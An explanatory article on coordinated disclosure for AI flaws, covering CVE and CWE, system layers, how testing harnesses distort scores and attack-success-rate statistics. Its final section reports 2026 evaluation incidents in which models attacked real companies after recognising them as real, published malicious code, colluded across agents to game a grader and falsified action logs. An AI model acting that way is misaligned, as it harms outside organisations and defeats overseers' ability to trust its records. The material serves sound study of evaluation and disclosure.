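# Disclosing vulnerabilities in AI models: model weaknesses, test harness findings and CVE claims

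## What a vulnerability report is, and which part of an AI system it can concern

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling the people who make, run and use a piece of software about a security fault in it. The practice developed around operating systems, browsers and web servers, and researchers now send reports about AI systems through many of the same channels. A report may concern an ordinary programming error in a chatbot's website, or it may concern the behaviour of the model, the large set of learned numbers that produces the chatbot's replies. In the second case, an engineer will find no faulty line of code to correct. Researchers therefore often use the wider word "flaw" for any reportable failure of an AI system, including those outside the security definition of a vulnerability.

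### From report to advisory

The established procedure is coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), in which the finder first tells those who can fix the fault and later tells the public, on an agreed timetable. According to *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, the purpose is to reduce the attacker's advantage while the fault is being repaired. The guide comes from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that mediates between researchers and vendors. A public warning without a remedy can help attackers more than users, but users still have a claim to know what is wrong with the products they depend on. CERT/CC knows of no formula for balancing these concerns.

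Disclosure usually has six phases. Someone discovers the fault and then reports it to the vendor. The vendor checks that the report is accurate and decides how urgent it is, then develops and tests a remedy, ideally a patch. A public notice, called an advisory, then describes the fault and the remedy. Finally, the organisations that run the software install the patch. A coordinator such as CERT/CC may join when many vendors share a fault, or when the reporter and vendor are in conflict.

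The embargo is the period in which the parties keep the fault from the public so that the vendor can fix it. A leak becomes more likely with each additional party and week, and a second researcher may find the fault independently. CERT/CC considers evidence that attackers already use the fault a strong reason to publish sooner. Vendors sometimes stop answering, and some reporters then publish on their own. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* accepts this in simple cases but advises reporters to send the vendor a draft of the advisory first.

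Much of this process is easier with preparation. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* recommends that maintainers set up a way to receive reports, a private place to develop patches and a list of people to inform under embargo, and that they find a contact who can supply a CVE identifier.

### The number, the authority, the class and the score

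A CVE identifier is a public number for one vulnerability, such as CVE-2024-3303. Vendors, customers and researchers use the number to confirm that they are discussing the same fault. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a voluntary international programme. A vulnerability should get a number whether or not a fix exists, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026). Each number has a CVE record, which must name at least one product that is or may be affected, give the type or cause of the fault, describe it in prose and link to public information about it.

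The numbers come from CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), organisations that can each assign them within a stated scope. Many are software companies that number the faults in their own products. Others are research firms, national response teams or companies that run bug bounties (rewards for reported faults). The CNA whose scope fits best, often the vendor, has the first chance to assign a number. If the vulnerability is already public and that CNA declines or doesn't respond within 72 hours, one of the bodies that supervise the CNAs must judge the case and, if it finds a vulnerability, direct another CNA to assign the number. The reporter's position is weaker before publication. If the vendor's CNA sees no vulnerability at that stage, the reporter has to go through the programme's dispute procedure.

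The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product that ...", causing harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. This means that someone reads data they should not see, alters data they should not change, or stops a system from working. The definition also includes conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". People disagree about whether a model's bad behaviour fits either part of the definition.

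The American non-profit MITRE maintains a catalogue of the "weaknesses" in that definition, called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* describes a weakness as an underlying condition that can lead to vulnerabilities in many products, and a vulnerability as a specific instance in a specific product. Hundreds of CVE records can therefore correspond to one CWE entry. The most important entry for chatbots is CWE-1427, which covers products that build a model's input from outside data in a way that prevents the model from distinguishing that data from the developer's instructions.

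The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10. In its current versions, a score from 4.0 to 6.9 is medium, from 7.0 to 8.9 high, and from 9.0 critical. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that CVSS does not measure risk. The base score reflects only features of the vulnerability itself, such as how hard the attack is and how much data it exposes, and not whether anyone is exploiting it. When a vendor withholds all details, analysts at NIST's National Vulnerability Database assume the worst and enter a 10.0, so a high score can also reflect missing information.

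NIST announced in April 2026 that it would stop trying to analyse every CVE. It also no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the CNA has supplied one (The Hacker News, 2026). Since the CNA is often the vendor, the only official score for flaws in many products will be the maker's own.

The record for CVE-2024-3303 shows these parts together. GitLab, whose platform programmers use to store and discuss code, learned through its bug bounty that an attacker could extract the contents of a private discussion by giving an AI model a hidden instruction. GitLab is a CNA, so it assigned the CVE number itself. *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a listing by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, reproduces the record, which classes the fault as CWE-1427 and rates its severity 6.4, or medium. The possible loss of confidentiality was high, but the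 attack was complex and needed a low-level account and some action by a user. GitLab reserved the number in April 2024 and published the record in February 2025, with three repaired versions for customers to install.

CIRCL also lists a record for Windsurf, an AI code editor that took instructions from a file name. Tenable, a security company, assigned the record's number. The record lists one affected version and no fixed version.

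### The layers of a deployed AI system

GitLab could release a new version of its software. Whether a vendor can do the same for another AI flaw depends on which part of the system contains the flaw.

The weights, the numbers set by training, are the lowest layer of an AI system. The model uses them to compute what comes next in a text, piece by piece. A developer cannot delete one unwanted behaviour from the weights the way a programmer deletes a line of code. The usual remedy is more training, which may change other behaviour as well.

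Refusal training is one such round of extra training. The developer shows the model examples of declining requests, such as a request to explain how to make a weapon, until it declines similar requests by itself. This training changes the same weights that store everything else the model has learned. If the developer publishes the weights, users can train the refusals away, and the developer cannot update copies that people have already downloaded.

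Classifiers are separate programs, often smaller models, that check the user's request, the model's reply or both, and block what they classify as forbidden. A provider can replace a classifier overnight without changing the model. A safeguard is any measure intended to stop misuse, including refusal training and classifiers.

Most companies that build on a large model send text to the provider's programming interface (API) and receive the reply, rather than running the model themselves. The interface checks who is calling, may store conversations, and determines how much a caller can learn about the model's internal calculations. It can have the same faults as any other web service. A failure in the interface or the classifiers is a provider-level weakness, since it lies in the service around the model.

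The outermost layer is the product harness, the software around a model that lets it act for users. It consists of the system prompt (standing instructions from the product's maker), tools, memory and permissions. A model by itself only produces text. When it writes a request to open a file, the harness opens the file, and it also controls which files the model can access.

One company may own every layer, as when a provider offers a chatbot on its own model, or a small firm may own only the product harness and rent the rest. An investigator can test whether a failure comes from the model or the harness by keeping the same weights and changing the harness. If the failure recurs, it is a model-level weakness.

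Researchers also use "harness" for the software and settings that a tester puts around a model to run and score a test: the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts, the sandbox (a sealed-off computer environment) and the grader that marks the answers. This testing harness belongs to none of the layers above, and customers never use it. The two kinds of harness share a name because both feed text to a model and carry out the actions specified in its output. They can also run together, as when a tester examines a finished coding assistant by running its product harness inside a testing harness. "The fault was in the harness" can therefore mean either that customers are in danger or that a laboratory made a mistake that endangers nobody. The full terms, "product harness" and "testing harness", avoid this confusion.

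### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

The two best-known attacks on language models differ in who the attacker and the victim are. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and words a request to get output that the safeguards should block. A jailbreak is universal if it works across a wide range of harmful requests. Any harm falls on the people affected by what the user does with the answer, while the user's own account and files remain secure. CVSS grades damage to data and systems, so it gives little help in judging how serious a jailbreak is.

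In a prompt injection, the victim is usually the user. An outsider hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page, an email or a file name, and the model follows them against the interests of the user or the operator (the company that runs the product). This is possible because the model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. The attack in the Windsurf record above only required the user to work with a file whose name someone else had chosen.

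The standard vocabulary does not always follow this division. The definition of CWE-1427 that CIRCL reproduces contrasts "user-supplied inputs" with the developer's directives, so it also covers a user who persuades a product to ignore its own instructions, which many security writers call "direct" prompt injection. It still matters who is attacking, because that affects the repair. The provider has the safeguards, so it does most of the work of defending against a jailbreak. The product's maker can do a great deal about prompt injection without changing the model, for example by denying it the tool that would send the stolen data out.

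### One symptom, four possible causes

An invented example shows why the layers matter. An insurance company gives its staff a chatbot made by a software firm, which rents the model from the provider that trained it. A researcher with a staff account asks about the holiday rules, and the reply includes a passage from a colleague's private medical letter. The researcher sends the software firm a report that reads, "Your chatbot reveals private files."

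| Layer at fault | What happened | What would point to it | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product harness | The search tool opens files with an administrator's rights and passed the letter to the model | The tool's log lists the letter under the researcher's question | The software firm, by limiting the tool to the user's own rights |
| Programming interface | The provider's service mixed up two conversations and delivered a reply meant for the colleague | No tool opened the letter, and the provider's log has the passage in the colleague's conversation | The provider, for every product that uses the interface |
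| Classifier | The firm let the chatbot read personnel files and relied on the provider's classifier to block medical details, which it missed | The classifier also passes the letter when a tester submits it alone | The provider, by retraining the classifier or making it stricter |
| Weights | The letter had leaked onto the internet and into the training data, and the model recites it | The passage comes back when a tester queries the model with no files or tools attached | The provider, by further training; a classifier can block the passage in the meantime |

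A flaw in one layer can sometimes be repaired in another. In the third row, the software firm could remove the chatbot's access to the personnel files and end the leak without waiting for the provider. With prompt injection, more than one layer can be at fault. If someone had hidden an instruction in the holiday rules telling the model to fetch the letter, the fault would lie both in the model, which followed the instruction, and in the product harness, which gave it access to the letter. Repairing either might stop the attack.

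An outside researcher sees only the reply. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, lists what someone needs to reproduce such a failure in an AI product: the prompts, the access the user had granted to connected services, the state of the model, changes to its memory and the behaviour of the provider's servers. It notes that ordinary vulnerability forms rarely include these. A reporter can supply the first two, but much of the rest is in logs that only the software firm or the provider can read. Somebody therefore has to work out whose flaw it is during the vendor's check of the report, a phase that is routine for ordinary software.

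That check should include asking the colleague whether the letter exists, because language models invent plausible documents and the medical letter may be one of them. Even if the letter is real, the researcher may have pasted it into an earlier test message, and a script may have carried it over into the next conversation. In that case the chatbot has disclosed only what the researcher gave it, and the researcher's testing harness needs repair.

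## When the result comes from the test: scores that change with the testing harness

A test score depends on both the model and the testing harness, but people who repeat the score often name only the model. Readers can then mistake a fault in the test for a weakness in the model. Vulnerability reports can lead to the same mistake, because a claim that an attack "works 30% of the time" is also a test score.

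### One model, two scores

In September 2026 OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra, which scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark on the same day. The benchmark consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested Astra in two harnesses and reports both scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

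A game takes many turns, and at each turn the model can use only what the harness passes to it. In the Standard harness, the model writes notes and chooses which ones to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. When the conversation grows long, this harness condenses the earlier part so the model can build on work it has already done.

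This difference affected the score more than how much the model reasoned. With reasoning turned off, Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, well above its best score in the Standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

Both scores are valid. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies through the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter to see how well a model does with the features its own provider built for it. Someone choosing between Astra and a rival's model needs the Standard score, while a developer who plans to use the provider's features needs the Provider Adapter score.

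Many reports compared scores from different harnesses, according to *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article from the technology news site TNW. They set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model tested on the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, so the reports exaggerated a real improvement. Changes to the harness could have raised Sol's score too. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a threefold gain for Sol from retained reasoning and condensed conversations.

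Harness makers now advertise such gains. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had 30.16% on the leaderboard. This is a vendor's claim about its own product and deserves less weight than ARC Prize's figures, but it also suggests that scores depend on the harness.

A researcher who used only the Standard harness could have reported that Astra loses track of long tasks. The failure would have been real and repeatable, but not a model-level weakness, because it largely disappears when the same weights run in the other harness.

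### Tests that reject correct answers

Both ARC-AGI-3 harnesses worked as intended, but in other cases the test itself is faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems in which a model changes a piece of software and automatic tests check the result. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*. The company had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported.

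The audit found that 59.4% of the audited problems had serious faults in their tests or description that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve, even for the best model or a human programmer. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required particular implementation details and so rejected working solutions. For example, a test might call a function by a name that the problem description never mentions.

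The 59.4% amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set. The higher percentage can't be applied to all 500 because OpenAI deliberately chose problems that a model kept failing. But a critic would cite those same failures as evidence of a model's weakness. As models solve more of the sound problems, the faulty ones make up a growing share of the remaining failures. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark, were broken.

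Faulty tests can also inflate a model's score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, has two examples. In a biology test, the model had to find which of five designed proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many were correct. Some interim versions of the model worked out that only one was correct because the label of a setting in the test environment contained "single_true". In a test of writing attacks on known browser vulnerabilities, Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspects that the model had seen some of them in training. On one task, it failed to exploit the assigned vulnerability, recalled a different one by its CVE number and used that instead.

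### A test with the safeguards off

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Astra before its release and reported on 28 September 2026 that the model had carried out supply-chain attacks in simulation. These attacks plant malicious code in software that other people's products depend on. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

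According to the system card, AISI gave Astra a difficult cybersecurity exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models generated all the tool responses, so Astra could not reach any real system, whereas models in some other tests that year did. In the simulation, Astra invented identities to deceive developers and contributed malicious code to open-source projects unrelated to the exercise.

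AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block this kind of activity. It does this to find out what a model can do without its filters. AISI has said that the public does not get models in the form it used for an earlier test, which had the filters off and internet access on. The 29.2% therefore measures the model's behavior in a simulated environment, not how often the released product would attack anyone. The figure is still useful to the provider because classifiers sometimes fail, and any tendency in the weights can then affect what the model does.

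The harness influenced the result in at least two ways. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. A human supervisor might have said no. The wording of the task mattered even more. According to AISI figures in the system card, Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The phrase "despite being told not to" in the Help Net Security title fits the second set of instructions much better than the first.

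The 12% in the system card also differs from the 29.2% that AISI published later in the month. A reader who has only the two percentages cannot tell whether the model version, the scenarios or the scoring changed.

AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its results. In its reasoning, Astra often wrote that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified errors in the simulation. If the model attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation, the test is much weaker evidence of how it would act on real systems. But the system card gives a reason not to dismiss the results: in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions.

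OpenAI's test of a similar tendency ranked the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI planted an easier, forbidden target in the software around very hard hacking exercises. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol made a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. OpenAI also ran this test without its cyber safeguards. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, reports 48% for Sol and 0% for Astra on a test of this kind. It calls Astra the company's most aligned model, meaning the one whose behaviour best matches what people intend.

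Both sets of results can be correct. OpenAI's forbidden targets were two services in the test's own infrastructure, while AISI's were simulated open-source projects on the internet, and a model may treat these differently. But neither test alone can show that one model generally respects its limits better than the other. OpenAI warns in the system card that a rate of zero on its two planted targets does not show that Astra would respect every boundary.

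A later AISI test combined disabled safeguards with a fault in the environment. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in December 2026, Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. AISI disclosed that a misconfigured router had let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. If Sol had the same opening, its failures suggest that the opening alone was not enough to take control of the network. It is unknown how often the newer models would have succeeded from the intended starting point.

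### What an attack success rate counts

Researchers usually report the strength of a jailbreak or prompt injection as an attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two such rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and each estimate is accurate. They illustrate the first condition with the mistake of comparing two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one. Published comparisons of jailbreaks often make a similar mistake.

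In one example, Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreak succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and a rival method on 31%. For each request, they collected 392 replies with their jailbreak (eight under each of 49 settings) and one with the rival method. A scoring program then picked the most promising of the 392 for the grader.

The effect of extra attempts is easy to calculate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

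1 − (1 − p)^K.

If attempts are independent, an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and 98% in 392. A reported success rate therefore means very little without the number of attempts.

The formula assumes that every request has the same chance of success. The average can also be 1% because one request in a hundred always succeeds and the other 99 never do. A hundred attempts at each request would then still succeed for only 1% of requests, instead of the 63% the formula gives.

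Chouldechova and colleagues found that temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words, affects how the chances of success are spread across requests. In two versions of Meta's Llama 2, the success rate for single attempts stayed at about 20% across most temperatures. The share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose with temperature, because more requests had a small chance of success rather than almost none.

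They also sent a Llama 2 model 160 plain requests from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks, with no jailbreak added. They sent each one 50 times at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in that comparison had reached 88% on the same model, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The graders were not identical, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, anyone who reports a new jailbreak on the basis of many attempts should show that it works better than repeating the plain request.

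A test with no successes also leaves the true success rate uncertain. An attack that works 1% of the time will fail 300 times in a row about 5% of the time, since 0.99^300 is about 0.049. After 300 straight failures, the upper 95% bound on the success rate is therefore about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts approximates this bound well, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a success. A provider that has seen 300 straight failures still can't rule out a 1% success rate, which would give an attacker with 100 attempts a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

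This calculation also requires independent attempts. At a temperature of zero, a model gives much the same reply to the same prompt each time, so 300 repetitions give little more information than one.

The Astra system card shows how to avoid some of these problems. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, ran 1,810 prompt injection attacks against OpenAI's models. The card reports that the estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. If all scenarios were equally difficult, these figures would correspond to about 0.6% and 2.1% per attempt. In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of prompt injections, but this was an average over single queries and came from a different set of attacks. Without these details, the 99.79% and 8.5% figures would wrongly seem to contradict each other.

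### Errors by the grader

People rarely read every output of a large test. The grader is often another language model, and it makes mistakes of two kinds: it misses harmful outputs and it flags harmless ones. Chouldechova and colleagues give the rate that a test will report on average:

reported rate = (share of harmful outputs caught × true rate) + (share of harmless outputs wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate)).

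Suppose 2% of 1,000 outputs are harmful, and a grader catches 90% of the harmful outputs but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It flags 18 of the 20 harmful outputs and 49 of the 980 harmless ones. The test therefore reports 67 successes, a rate of 6.7% when the true rate is 2%, and 73% of the flags are false.

The same grader would also make a repair look less effective than it was. If the provider halved the true rate to 1%, the reported rate would fall only from 6.7% to about 5.9%, and even removing the weakness altogether would lower it only to 5%.

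A tester who knows the grader's error rates can reverse the formula to recover the true 2%. When harmful outputs are rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in those rates. If the grader wrongly flags 6% of harmless outputs instead of 5%, the same 6.7% corresponds to a true rate of only about 0.8%.

Repeated attempts make false flags much worse. Suppose a model never produces a harmful reply, but the grader wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies. If the grader's errors are independent and each request is tested 50 times, the grader will flag at least one reply for about 92% of the requests. A tester who counts a request as broken after one flag would report that the model failed on nearly all of them.

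A grader can also be harsher on one model than on another. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 50%. The grader judges 80% of each system's outputs correctly but reports rates of 60% and 46%, because its errors are mostly false flags on the first system and mostly misses on the second. The researchers cite a study that found a similar problem in practice. Its graders often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of replying for a harmful one, a mistake they rarely made with other models. Some jailbreaks add nonsense characters to the request, and graders may also wrongly flag the confused replies that result.

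Even a perfect grader cannot make up for badly chosen requests. One of the "harmful" requests in the earlier comparison of jailbreaks asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering only one of the comparison's ten requests under political activities would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy. They judged seven others borderline and two harmless.

### Settings that belong in the report

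Anyone who wants to check an attack success rate needs to know how the tester obtained it. A report should give at least:

- the exact model version, since a provider may change a model without changing its name (OpenAI notes that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch);
- the system prompt and the task instructions, which in workplace tests of Sol cut the rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% when OpenAI added rules on when to ask for the user's approval;
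- the tools the model could use, and what the harness let it remember between steps;
- which safeguards were on, because OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on Astra without production safeguards, while Gray Swan tested a version with safeguards enabled;
- the temperature and any other settings that affect randomness;
- the number of attempts per request, the rule for counting a success and any limit on computing time, since AISI has found that raising such limits changes the difficulty of the tasks that AI agents can solve;
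- the grader, its written definition of success and its error rates for the model and the attack in question.

Reporters who test through an API can supply most of this. Those who test a finished product should state which settings they could not see.

### Control tests for attribution

Once the settings are recorded, a tester can change one part of the test at a time and see whether the result changes.

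| Control test | If the result recurs | If the result disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same model in another harness | The model probably has the weakness, especially if the two harnesses differ a lot | Something in the first harness contributed, such as its instructions, tools or grader |
| Run another model in the same harness | The test may be producing the result, or the models may share a weakness | The first model contributed, at least under these conditions |
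| Have people check the graded outputs | The behaviour occurred, but its cause is still open | The grader was wrong, and the tester should correct or withdraw the rate |

The human check is a sensible first step because the other two tests depend on the grader. If both harnesses use the same faulty grader, its errors will recur and look like a weakness in the model. Reviewers should also read some outputs that the grader passed. In the example of 1,000 outputs, reading the 67 flagged ones would expose all 49 false flags but neither of the two harmful outputs that the grader missed. A random sample of 100 of the 933 unflagged outputs would include at least one of those two only about a fifth of the time.

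When testers run the same model in a second harness, they need to make enough attempts. A weakness that appears in 1% of attempts has about a 60% chance of not appearing in 50, so a short second test can wrongly suggest that the model doesn't have it. Testers should also compare results with safeguards on and off, keeping everything else unchanged. If an attack succeeds with the classifier off and fails with it on, the model has the weakness and the classifier is blocking the attack. If the attack succeeds in both cases, the provider needs to fix both the model and the classifier.

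Running another model in the same harness is the hardest of these tests to interpret. When every model fails a programming problem, the problem may be impossible, as many in SWE-bench Verified were. When the same jailbreak appears to work on several models, the grader may be wrong, or the models may share a weakness because their developers trained them similarly. Only a person who reads the outputs can tell these cases apart. A difference between models is also less conclusive than it looks, since AISI and OpenAI ranked Astra and Sol in opposite orders. Comparison with other models was also contested in the 2026 dispute over a jailbreak of Anthropic's model Fable 5.

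Many vulnerability reports do not need a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt from their criticism testing that aims only to show that a bad behaviour is possible, and one harmful output that a person has confirmed is enough for that purpose. The reporter needs a rate, and the controls that go with it, to claim that the attack is reliable, that one model is more vulnerable than another, or that a fix has worked.

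## Evaluations that reached real systems in 2026

AISI's simulation kept Astra away from real computers, but in other 2026 tests of hacking skills, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic and Meta mainly blamed a faulty testing harness. Such a fault can explain how a model reached a real system, but the model may still need fixing if it carried on when it had good reason to stop.

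### Three breaches in Anthropic's tests

The most detailed account of such a fault is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026). The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into another machine and retrieve hidden information, called the flag. Irregular, a contractor that runs security tests for AI companies, supplied the environment. Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were online because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic's instructions also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. The models had been through Anthropic's usual safety training, but they ran without the classifiers and monitoring that it uses for released products.

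Three models reached real systems. Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target and found a real company whose web address matched the fictional company's name. It attacked that company in four runs, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Its written reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the company as real in all four runs. This recognition did not make it stop in any of them, and in two it decided that the company must be part of the exercise.

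Mythos 5 published malicious code on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The code was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had noted that publishing the code would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the machines' clocks showed the year 2026.

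An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later recognized that the target was a real system unrelated to the exercise and stopped.

The false instruction largely excuses the first steps of each attack. A human tester whose employer said the network was sealed would probably attack whatever was on it. But the instruction doesn't excuse what Opus 4.7 did after it recognised a real company.

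Mythos 5 is a harder case because it still believed it was in a simulation. Stopping inside a simulation would have lost Anthropic one test result, while continuing outside one would harm strangers, so even a modest chance that the registry was real was a good reason to stop. Anthropic also says the lengths Mythos 5 went to were less than ideal, whatever the model believed, and plans more training on this. It adds that the research model should have stopped sooner.

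Anthropic judges the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the main fault lay in the test and its supervision. It says both companies could have checked the internet connections and logs more carefully, and that it is approaching the repairs as if the responsibility were its own.

### The same contractor at Meta and Google

During cybersecurity testing, Meta's model Muse Spark exploited a vulnerability in another company's systems. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson's statement of 5 August, which attributed the model's internet access to "a misconfiguration by Irregular". An unnamed source told Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, that the model had also changed the other company's internal systems.

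Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, also during a test by Irregular, according to a news report that Willison (2026) excerpts. The report also links Irregular to an incident at OpenAI. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI has said this incident was separate from the Hugging Face breach described below.

When models from four developers go wrong in one contractor's tests, the control tests for attribution point first to something the tests had in common, though they don't rule out a weakness that the models share. Meta's quoted explanation accounts for the internet connection, but not for whether Muse Spark recognised that its target was real. Without that information, an outsider can't tell whether Muse Spark behaved more like Opus 4.7 or like the research model that stopped.

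### The Hugging Face breach

Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's case an agent got online by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, whereas the Meta and Anthropic cases involved configuration errors.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a given software vulnerability into a working attack. Their instructions allowed them to use only the assigned vulnerability. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took credentials, some private data and four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers turned off.

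OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They realised the attack was unethical and outside their tasks, but expected it to help the group cheat and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

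The test itself encouraged cheating. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. OpenAI had also launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for days, so those with impossible tasks had plenty of time and many other agents to talk to.

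Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. They didn't submit them because they believed a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify any flags obtained this way. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI had no grader that read the transcripts, so the agents could have scored full marks with the flags they already had.

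An impossible task explains why an agent looks for another way to succeed, but not why it attacks an outside company after recognising that this is out of bounds, when it could report that the task can't be done. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Even without malice, the agents took a company's credentials.

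OpenAI's and METR's reports differ on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI's describes them as looking for solutions to copy, in which case protecting the answers better would be an obvious remedy. If METR is right that the agents were mainly trying to fool the grader, hiding the answers would have helped less.

The reports also differ on tampering. OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate records of the agents' actions, but that none affected the logs shown to its graders or monitors. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which agents had falsified part of the record of their actions. These falsifications were small, obvious trials, and the two reports may refer to different logs. Even so, investigators can't rely on a transcript to attribute a failure if the model was able to change that transcript.

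METR's evidence has limits. OpenAI set the period, agreed the questions with METR and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says it noted any redaction that mattered to its conclusions. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a broader pattern. METR also had to rely on Sol, one of the models in the attack, to read most of the transcripts.

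In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI accepts that both the models and the test environment were at fault, and describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

### "It was only a misconfiguration"

This argument is strongest for the tests by Irregular. It explains how the models could reach outside companies and, in Anthropic's case, why they took those companies for legitimate targets. It also suggests that the most urgent repair is to keep the test machines offline, which would have prevented harm to outside organisations however badly the models reasoned.

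The open connection doesn't explain why Anthropic's models reacted differently to evidence that their targets were real. All three had that connection and the same false instruction, yet Opus 4.7 carried on and the research model stopped. The difference must therefore come from the models, the scenarios or chance. Anthropic warns that this was not a controlled comparison. The scenarios differed, and the research model may have met clearer evidence.

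The argument is weakest for the Hugging Face breach, because similar behaviour had appeared earlier in other environments. In May, during training, an agent that could not open the files it needed for a spreadsheet task tried to break through the block on internet access. OpenAI later found that this kind of probing had become more common over one of the training runs that led to the research model. Training rewarded the probing when it helped an agent complete a task. The weights were still changing, so this isn't a strict test of one model in two harnesses, but it is good evidence that ExploitGym exposed a weakness already in the model.

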